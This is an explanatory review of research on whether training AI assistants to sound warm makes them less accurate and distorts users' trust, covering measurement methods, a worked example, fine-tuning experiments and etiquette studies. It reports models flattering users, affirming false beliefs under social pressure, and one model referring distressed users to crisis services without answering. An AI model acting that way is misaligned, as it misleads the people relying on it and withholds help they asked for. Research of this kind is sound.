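# Does training AI assistants to be warm and likable worsen users' trust calibration?

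## What warmth, trust and reliance mean and how they are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and give advice in ordinary conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Its developer then trains it further to act as an assistant. Some of that training is meant to make it sound friendly, patient and encouraging, which users tend to like. But assistants also make mistakes, and a wrong answer often reads much like a right one, so users have to decide whether to accept each answer. Researchers call the match between a user's trust and an assistant's actual accuracy *trust calibration*. The question is whether training for warmth makes that match worse.

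Warmth training could worsen users' trust calibration in two ways. It may make the model less accurate, so that a user who trusts it as much as before now trusts it too much. A warm tone may also lead users to accept more answers even though the answers are no better. Either effect can occur without the other, and a study that detects one will usually miss the other. Scoring a model against an answer key doesn't measure how users respond, and showing people the same answers in a friendly and a neutral tone holds accuracy constant. The terms therefore need careful definition before any results are considered.

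### Warmth

The term "warmth" comes from social psychology. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) reviews evidence that people who meet a stranger first want to know whether the stranger means well, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions. Warmth is the stranger's perceived intent, which includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence is their perceived ability, which includes intelligence, skill and efficacy. The *stereotype content model* sorts social groups along the same two dimensions. For example, American respondents rated older people high on warmth and low on competence, and rich people the reverse.

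According to the same review, people judge warmth before competence and give it more weight in how they feel about someone. The two dimensions are distinct, but when people judge a single individual, their ratings of both tend to rise together, though only modestly (the halo effect). A user may therefore give a friendly chatbot some credit for knowing pharmacology, even though its manner is no evidence that it does.

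People judge software by its warmth and competence. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, reported nine studies in which people saw systems as warmer when the systems pursued interests aligned with human ones, and as more competent when they operated without human oversight. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, defined a language model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, and so to see it as friendly, sociable and trustworthy. Warmth has that meaning from here on. It describes the impression a model's wording makes on a reader and does not require the model to have intentions.

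Researchers measure warmth by asking people to rate the text, or by running a program that scores how closely the wording resembles talk between friends rather than strangers. Ibrahim and colleagues did both. Rating scales for warmth can overlap with trust because psychologists count "trustworthy" as part of warmth, so an experimenter who finds that warmth goes with trust may have measured the same thing twice. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* dropped that item from its warmth scale for this reason, leaving friendly, well-intentioned, warm, good-natured and sincere, but not all studies take this precaution.

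Liking depends on warmth much as respect depends on competence, but it is the user's overall reaction and has other sources. For example, a user can like a curt assistant because it is quick. Warmth has two components, which *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* labels morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) and sociability (open, friendly, likeable), with morality carrying more weight in the impressions people form. Emojis and cheerful greetings are plainly meant to convey sociability. Whether they also make a program seem honest is a separate question that bears more directly on trust.

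People can find something warm without much anthropomorphism, the psychological term for ascribing human qualities to things that are not human. In *Calm beats cute* (2026), a study of companion robots, an animal-like robot received an average warmth rating of 4.12, about the same as two humanoid designs (4.00 and 3.91) and far above a machine-like one (2.35).

The most important distinction is between warmth and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A reply can be sycophantic without being warm, such as a curt "Correct" to someone who has named the wrong capital of France. It can also be warm while disagreeing, as when a doctor kindly corrects a patient's mistaken belief. In practice the two overlap somewhat, because compliments are a normal part of being friendly. "Great question" is warm, but it is also flattery if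 the question was poor. If an experiment includes such praise in its "warm" condition, the result may be due to warmth, flattery or both.

The simplest way to make a model warm is to instruct it to be. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told an assistant to open with a greeting that praised the question and to end with emojis. Another way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on further examples. Ibrahim and colleagues had a model rewrite real chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the content, and then trained five models on the rewritten replies, a method they call *warmth fine-tuning*. Models can also become warmer through training on preference data, which records which of two answers people liked better. If people prefer friendlier answers, this training makes the model friendlier, even if its developers didn't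 intend that. The method matters because a fixed greeting need not affect the substance of an answer, while fine-tuning changes the model that produces the substance and so may change more than the style.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on trust in machines uses the distinction between trust and reliance that Lee and See drew in *Trust in automation* (2004), with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as a pilot leaving the autopilot on or a chatbot user accepting an answer or acting on it.

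Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that forms from beliefs about a machine, which in turn come from experience and hearsay. The attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to an action unless something gets in the way. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. For this reason, they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

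They also separated two ways for trust to go wrong. With *overtrust*, people trust a system more than its abilities justify. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. With *distrust*, people trust a system less than its abilities justify, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Whether people trust a machine too much therefore depends on how their trust compares with what the machine can do, not on the level of trust alone.

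Lee and See listed three bases for trust in a system: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose corresponds to benevolence between people, so warmth fits most naturally there. A user who senses good intentions in an assistant has a reason to trust it apart from its track record. Drawing on research on close relationships, Lee and See add that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. A worrying hypothesis is that, if this holds for chatbots, trust that came from tone might be slow to fall when users see evidence of error.

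In experiments, people's attitudes towards a system can differ from their behaviour. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, researchers made an automated aid more reliable over time for one group and less reliable for another. People adjusted their use of its advice accordingly, but their trust ratings did not change. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI systems hallucinate, reason shallowly and are weak at mathematics, but they still relied on those systems heavily. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work in which stated trust and behaviour were strongly related, as well as work in which they differed so clearly that the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

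In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust predicted how far the doctors moved towards an AI system's advice, but accounted for only 5.8% of the variation between them. Doctors with higher trust were more likely to switch to the system's correct advice, and less likely to stand by their own correct judgement when the advice was wrong. Higher trust was therefore associated with more reliance overall, but not with better judgement about when to rely on the system.

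### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Researchers usually measure trust by asking users about it. The standard instrument is the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale, which now also has a three-item short form. Scores on both versions change when experimenters make a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short form predict whether people intend to rely on the system. However, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), which reviews such instruments, points out that a high or low score "alone cannot establish good judgment".

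A trust rating alone cannot show whether users trust an assistant too much. Suppose users rate their trust in a neutral assistant at 4.8 out of 7 and in a warm one at 5.3. Accuracy is measured as a percentage of answers, and points on a trust scale can't be converted into that percentage. If users had been too suspicious of the neutral assistant, the extra half point may be an improvement. The rating also covers the assistant as a whole, so it doesn't show whether users trust its right answers more than its wrong ones. A finding that warmth raises trust ratings is therefore about attitudes, and it is evidence about calibration only if researchers compare those attitudes with how often the assistant is right.

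One remedy is to ask for trust in the same units as accuracy. If a user believes that 90% of an assistant's answers are right and only 80% are, the user overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. To score calibration, they grouped the answers by the probability people gave, compared the average probability in each group with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences. On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy by a wide margin.

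Steyvers and colleagues also measured *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a person gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one when one of each is picked at random, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is about length, not warmth, but it shows that a feature of style can raise people's belief in an answer without helping them judge whether it is true, which is also the concern about a friendly tone.

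### Counting acceptances

The other remedy is to watch what people do. Two rates are basic, and both are conditional probabilities (the upright bar means "given that the answer is"):

- overreliance rate = P(accept | wrong)
- underreliance rate = P(reject | right)

Some common measures of reliance don't show whether the reliance was appropriate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the AI was right. Agreement may also involve no reliance at all if the user had already reached the same answer. For this reason, most of the studies recorded the user's own answer first and then let the user revise it, so that researchers could look separately at cases where the user and the AI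 initially disagreed.

Behind the two rates lie two different properties of the user. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separated them with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a correct answer. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and let z turn each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

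- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination is high when the user accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones. Response bias is the user's general willingness to accept answers, right or wrong, and a negative value means that the user leans towards accepting. Users who become more willing to accept answers usually show less underreliance but more overreliance, whereas better discrimination can reduce both.

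Whether it helps to make people more willing to accept AI advice depends on how willing they already are. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, mostly of people making yes-or-no judgements with AI advice about things like skin lesions, fake videos and hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were thus more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Berger and colleagues showed that when an AI is more accurate than its users, accepting more of its advice improves their decisions even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad.

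### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. An assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its user accepts 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A decision is correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The user therefore makes 760 correct decisions, accepting 680 right answers and rejecting 80 wrong ones, but also accepts 120 wrong answers.

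Suppose a warm tone doubles the odds that the user accepts any given answer. (Odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, so 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, and doubling that gives 3 to 1, or 75%.) Acceptance of right answers then rises from 85% to about 92%. Suppose also that warmth training cuts the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 73%, which is close to the average fall that Ibrahim and colleagues measured in their warmth-trained models. The table gives all four combinations, to the nearest whole answer.

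| | Neutral tone, 80% accurate | Warm tone, 80% accurate | Neutral tone, 73% accurate | Warm tone, 73% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 680 | 735 | 621 | 671 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 150 | 162 | 203 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 80 | 50 | 108 | 67 |
| Correct decisions | 760 | 785 | 729 | 738 |

The first two columns differ only in tone. The warm tone raised the overreliance rate from 60% to 75%, with the user accepting 30 more wrong answers. But correct decisions also rose, from 760 to 785, because the user stopped rejecting 55 right answers. Warmth would therefore look dangerous in a study that measured only overreliance and helpful in one that measured only correct decisions. The warm tone made the user more willing to accept answers in general, but hardly changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ went from 0.78 to 0.72).

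The overall acceptance rate is no better as a guide. With the neutral tone, the user accepts 120 wrong answers and rejects 120 right ones. These errors cancel out in the total, so the user accepts 800 answers from an assistant that is right 800 times, and calibration looks perfect. With the warm tone, the user makes better decisions but accepts 885 answers, which looks like overreliance.

If accuracy falls as well, the result reverses. Compared with the original assistant, the user of the warm, less accurate one accepts 203 wrong answers instead of 120 and makes 738 correct decisions instead of 760. At 73% accuracy, the warm tone still raises correct decisions slightly, from 729 to 738, so the poorer answers account for the entire net loss. With these acceptance rates, the tone would reduce correct decisions only if accuracy fell below about 69%. A study of warmth that leaves out accuracy,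 or reports only one row of the table, can therefore reach a confident conclusion that does not apply to a real product.

Real data can likewise support opposite conclusions about how much users should trust a model. Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues were too confident in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they should have trusted the models less. But when they overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew little about the subject, so they would have scored a little better by deferring more.

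The example treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Rejecting a correct recipe does very little harm, while accepting a wrong dose of a drug may do a great deal. In the comparison at 80% accuracy, the warm tone leads users to accept 55 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones, so it does more harm than good once accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That threshold is easy to reach in medicine, law or personal finance. The tally is also generous in counting every rejected wrong answer as a correct decision. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the user the right one, but on an open question the user still has to find it.

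## How training for warmth changes a model's accuracy

The seven-point fall in accuracy in the worked example comes from the main experiment on this question, which Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in *Nature* in April 2026. They compared five models' answers before and after warmth fine-tuning, and the warm versions made more mistakes. It is less certain that the warmth itself caused the extra mistakes, because a partial replication in October 2026 found that accuracy fell about as much in models trained on similar conversations with no warmth added.

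### How the experiment worked

The training material came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users donated. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations by type of request, such as factual questions, creative writing, technical help and advice. They drew equally from each type so that the models would not learn to be warm in only one, for example creative writing. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

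They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite every reply in the voice of the user's closest friend. They told it to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we", while keeping all the facts, adding little length and avoiding emojis. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that GPT-4o had kept the content.

The five models were Llama-8b and Llama-70b from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. The numbers in the names are model sizes in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the rewritten conversations and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes.

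Both versions answered questions from four sets. The researchers took 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams). They reworded the MedQA questions so that a 15-year-old patient became, for example, the user's brother. The fourth set had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o marked a reply correct if any part of it agreed with the answer key. Two of the researchers also marked a sample of 235 replies by hand, and agreed with GPT-4o on 90% and 86% of them.

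### How much accuracy fell

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. Warmth fine-tuning raised them by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between tests and between models, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. Their project page includes an example about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model replied that it was fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

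The researchers then repeated the questions with a personal remark added. When the user sounded sad, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it narrowed to 5.24 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

In another version, the user also stated a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. Here the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals, which made them about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm a false belief. Most of the 11 points reflects a general loss of accuracy rather than extra sycophancy, because the warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher put that gap at 7.6 points across all versions of the questions in the article's preprint, *Training language models to be warm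 and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). A wrong belief therefore added about 3.4 points, which shows that warmth fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic.

Accuracy losses also differed greatly between models. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on the four tests combined, using the preprint's figures.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | User with a wrong belief | Sad user with a wrong belief |
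|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

After warmth training, Llama-8b lost almost no accuracy on plain questions, while Mistral-Small lost 15 points. When users expressed sadness, the loss was much larger in three models but smaller in the other two, including GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five. The average loss for sad users is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular model will behave.

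The article's abstract gives an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than 7.43 and fits the larger increases. The experiment had 90 combinations of model and question version, and error rates rose by at least 10 points in about a third of them, mostly with Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The largest increase was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b with a sad user who held a wrong belief. For a plain question from a user who reveals nothing personal, 7 points is a better estimate.

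Press coverage then confused percentage points with per cent. The confusion began with the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), in which the researchers themselves wrote that warm chatbots were up to 30% less accurate and made between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes. Neuroscience News, in *"Warm" AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie*, likewise reported that they were 10 to 30 percent more likely to make factual errors. The preprint's figures give a different picture. On plain questions, the five models' average error rate rose from 18.7% to 25.4%. That is just under 7 points, but it means 36% more mistakes and 8% less accuracy. "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes" is therefore too low for the average model, and "30% less accurate" is much too high. (The article gives an average relative increase of 60.3%. That figure averages the percentage increases on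 the four tests, and the disinformation test, where the original models made few errors, had one of the steepest.)

No human users took part, so these figures show that accuracy fell but don't measure whether users' trust was misplaced. Users who noticed the decline and became more cautious could be as well calibrated as before.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the training's purpose, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was the cause.

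The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which fell by 8.6 points on MMLU but lost almost no accuracy on plain questions in the main experiment. A general loss of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the other models' errors. They seem to have kept the facts but stated them less reliably in conversation.

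The warm models also kept their safeguards, refusing harmful requests on AdvBench about as often as the originals. Refusals complicate the main result slightly, because the researchers excluded refused questions from scoring on every test except disinformation. On MedQA, the original Llama-70b refused 633 times and its warm version only 50 times. If the original refused mostly hard questions, its score overstates its accuracy, and some of the warm model's extra errors came from attempting questions the original avoided. This cannot explain the largest losses, because Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b refused MedQA questions more often after warmth fine-tuning.

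Adjusting for reply length reduced the estimated effect only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Length could affect the comparison because warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals, and shorter replies were wrong slightly more often. Under the lenient marking rule, a longer reply also has more chances to include the right answer.

The most informative check was *cold fine-tuning*. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten versions. If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have made more errors too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of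 the comparisons.

This is good evidence that the style of the training replies matters, but cold fine-tuning can also change accuracy. It raised Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions by about 7 points, so part of the gap between warm and cold models may be a benefit of concise, direct answers rather than harm from warmth. Training on the original replies, without rewriting them, would have been a cleaner comparison. The researchers also didn't make a cold version of Mistral-Small, the model that lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

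Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm, with no further training. Accuracy tended to fall, but by less than after warmth training and not consistently. In the preprint's figures for plain questions, Qwen-32b lost 4.1 points and Llama-70b gained 4.4. When the user stated a wrong belief, Qwen-32b lost 9.3 points and Llama-70b hardly changed.

### Why warmth might cost accuracy

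Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in the human writing models learn from. People who want to protect a relationship often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. Warm wording and accommodating behaviour therefore tend to appear together in text, so training a model to write more warmly may also make it more accommodating. They also suggest that preference data may strengthen this link if the people who rate answers favour warmth over correctness.

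Some of their results fit this explanation. On average, the warm models did worst when a correct answer meant contradicting an emotional user. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) found a related pattern in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They had 13 small open models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often.

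However, playing a character made most of these models less sycophantic than they were by default. On a scale where 1 means agreeing every time, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as a plain assistant and 0.05 on average in character. An agreeable character may therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one but still less sycophantic than the plain assistant. Shah and colleagues measured agreement with opinions, not factual accuracy, so their results are relevant only to the accommodating half of the explanation.

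The losses on plain questions are harder to explain as attempts to avoid disagreement. If a TriviaQA question asks where Yves Saint Laurent was born and the user has not suggested an answer, the model has nobody to contradict, yet the warm models still lost 4.9 points on that test. Avoiding disagreement also does not explain one of the preprint's examples, in which the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war without American participation and then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

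The models may have learned more than a tone from the rewritten replies. The instructions told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings and to offer comfort when information was difficult, which can change what a reply emphasises. A check of 50 replies out of 3,667 could easily miss such changes. The models may also have picked up habits from the conversations themselves. When asked who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for a mix-up earlier in the conversation, although there had been no earlier exchange. It then named John Swinney instead of Alex Salmond, the correct answer.

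### A replication that blames the conversations

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. One version of each model learned from the original replies, and another from replies rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, on the three question sets both teams used to measure accuracy.

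| Test and training replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, original replies | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| TruthfulQA, warm replies | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| TriviaQA, original replies | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| TriviaQA, warm replies | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| MedQA, original replies | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| MedQA, warm replies | −3 | −4 | −9 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, and training on the warm replies lowered it by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the drop came from *distribution shift*, a mismatch between a model's training material and the tasks it later faces. ShareGPT consists of conversations with many turns, while the tests consist mostly of single factual questions. On this view, training on such conversations lowers a model's test scores regardless of the tone of the replies.

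This objection is serious, but it does not explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models lost little or no accuracy after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Perhaps the conversations reduce accuracy only when there are many more of them, since Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many. Or perhaps the conversations harmed the cold models too, and a concise style offset the harm. Deciding between these explanations would require training the five models from the *Nature* article on the original wording of the same 1,617 conversations, which neither team did.

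Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. Only TriviaQA, their third test, had open answers, and training on warm replies lowered accuracy on it more than training on the original replies did in two of the three models. The format may matter, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had lost hardly any accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Small models may also be easier to damage in general, as Llama-8b's drop on MMLU suggests. The replication therefore weakens the claim that warmth caused the whole 7-point loss, particularly in small models, but it does not rule out that warmth caused some of it.

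In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced ShareGPT with 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and had GPT-4o write warm answers to them. Accuracy on the same three tests now fell by only about half a point on average. But all three warm models scored lower on MASK, by 23, 9 and 13 points. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere. Warmth training might therefore affect a model's honesty under pressure more than its knowledge. The MASK scores were erratic, however. Every kind of ShareGPT training, warm or not, had roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's score.

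Shi and colleagues found little evidence that emotional messages reduce accuracy more in warm models than in the originals. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions and compared two of the original models with the warm versions from their second experiment. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 5 points for the warm Llama model and 4 for the original, and by 1 point for the warm DeepSeek model and 4 for the original. On a test of medical reasoning, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services without answering their question. The warm version's accuracy fell from 53% to 49%.

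Shi and colleagues, like Ibrahim and colleagues, found mixed results when they instructed models to be warm. A strong warmth instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. With the same instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 39% to 65% on mathematics but fell from 43% to 22% on medical reasoning. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long, detailed instruction happened to help the model reason through the mathematics problems. If so, an instruction to be warm can affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to warmth.

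### Warmth and accuracy in current models

The five models in the *Nature* article date from 2024. Current models are far more capable, and many reason step by step before they answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that such reasoning reduces sycophancy, especially when the model would have answered correctly without the user's influence, though models still abandoned some correct answers. Current assistants may therefore lose less accuracy from warmth than the 2024 models did. Large developers may also use more sophisticated training that balances warmth against accuracy. But Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like that in their study, so the results apply most directly to those products.

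The available evidence on the leading models compares finished products or different instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of warmth training. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a favourable answer over five messages. A separate model judged whether the assistant gave in and whether it properly acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances. An assistant that ignores feelings usually seems cold, though acknowledging them is not quite the same as using warm wording.

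With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the assistants were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke it. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 26.2%, but it failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 26.4% of the conversations that tested this. GPT-6-Astra had a sycophancy rate of 27.4% and failed to respond properly to feelings in only 0.9%, so a model can resist pressure without being cold. Almost all the sycophancy (94% of the failures) appeared after the assistant's first reply, so single-question tests like those of Ibrahim and colleagues would miss most of it.

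Pulipaka and colleagues also instructed the assistants to put accuracy first, which is roughly the reverse of training them to be warm. All eight became less sycophantic but worse at acknowledging feelings. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. This suggests that accuracy and coldness are linked to some extent in these models. The link is not fixed, because a prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth prevented most of the decline in acknowledging feelings in the four models tested.

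Developers' own reports also suggest that warmth and honesty can improve together. Anthropic treats warmth as a character trait that it scores in its tests, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the *System Card* (2026), the safety and capabilities report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a* of that summary says that warmth increased and deception-related behaviour fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two models, so the comparison cannot show whether the added warmth itself did any harm. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported much less sycophancy and hallucination than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" (overly discouraging) replies.

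## Friendly manner and trust in earlier machines

Even if developers could make models warmer without losing accuracy, a warm tone might still lead users to accept more wrong answers. Researchers studied this possibility long before chatbots, using cockpit aids, dispatching systems and simulated self-driving cars. They could set the machine's accuracy and vary its manner separately. Their results conflict. In the best-known experiment, people did better with a well-mannered aid, but in later ones they sometimes did better with a rude one.

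### Why manner might affect trust

Lee and See described three processes through which people come to trust a machine. In the *analytic* process, an operator notes when the machine was right or wrong and estimates how likely it is to be right next time. Lee and See doubted that people do much of this, since even experts seldom make conscious calculations when they decide.

In the *analogical* process, people judge a machine by the kind of thing it seems to be, using rules, roles and reputation. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the job. Machines have reputations too. False alarms usually make people slower to respond to a warning system, but in one experiment that Lee and See cite, a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the slowdown.

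In the *affective* process, people feel uneasy when a machine violates their expectations and comfortable when it meets them. Lee and See gave this process the most weight, arguing that feelings shape how people select and interpret evidence more than evidence shapes their feelings. They cited gambling experiments in which healthy players began to avoid risky choices before they consciously knew the choices were risky, while patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes kept choosing badly. Those experiments show that feelings guide risky decisions, but they did not test trust in machines.

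Manner could influence trust through the affective and analogical processes. A rude machine may irritate people, which lowers their trust. A machine that follows a profession's conventions may seem to belong to that profession, so people expect it to perform accordingly. Lee and See thought etiquette could promote appropriate trust, but warned that it could also give people "distorted expectations" if they put the machine in the wrong category. For example, a chatbot with the manner of an experienced nurse may lead a user to expect a nurse's knowledge.

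All this assumes that people react socially to machines. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that they do, even with very basic computers, an idea now known as *computers are social actors*. For instance, people asked to evaluate a computer were less critical when they answered on that same computer than elsewhere. People also respond to how software is worded. According to research that Lee and See cite, software that uses phrases like "You should definitely do this" appeals to dominant people, while "Perhaps you should do this" appeals to submissive ones.

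But people do not treat machines exactly as they treat colleagues. Lee and See describe an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they thought was another person. The same program ran the pump in both cases. Operators who believed that others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed person, but this belief made no difference to whether they delegated to the machine. Operators' trust was more closely related to delegation to the machine than to the person.

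Researchers of *automation etiquette* study how politely and considerately a machine communicates with its operator. Miller, who helped start the field, complained in 2000 that many adaptive interfaces behaved like small children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do. He had seen the same fault in his own project, a cockpit aid for helicopter crews that pilots found far too eager to help.

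Human crews in that project spent nearly a third of their time telling each other their intentions and plans. Miller's team therefore gave the aid a simple way to state its own intentions and take instructions. Performance seems to have improved, and pilots' acceptance of the aid rose even more. Good etiquette in this sense need not involve friendliness. The aid gave the pilots information they needed in the form they expected, which could make their trust better founded as well as higher.

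### An experiment with advice about engine faults

In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tested whether manners matter in a machine with no personality. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, worked in a simulated cockpit with an automated aid that gave information and advice about engine malfunctions. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time, and its manners were either good or bad. The bad manners consisted of repeated interruptions, not insults, though later accounts call the two versions polite and rude.

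People diagnosed faults better with the well-mannered aid and trusted it more. They performed almost as well with a well-mannered aid that was right 60% of the time as with an interrupting aid that was right 80% of the time. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that trust in these two aids was also comparable, and add that the original article did not explain why manners had this effect.

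People trusted both aids about equally, though one was wrong twice as often as the other, so their trust could not have matched the accuracy of both. This is strong evidence that manner distorts calibration if people were rating accuracy. If they were rating how much each aid helped them, similar ratings were reasonable, because they did about equally well with both. An aid that interrupts takes attention away from the instruments, which makes it less useful however good its advice.

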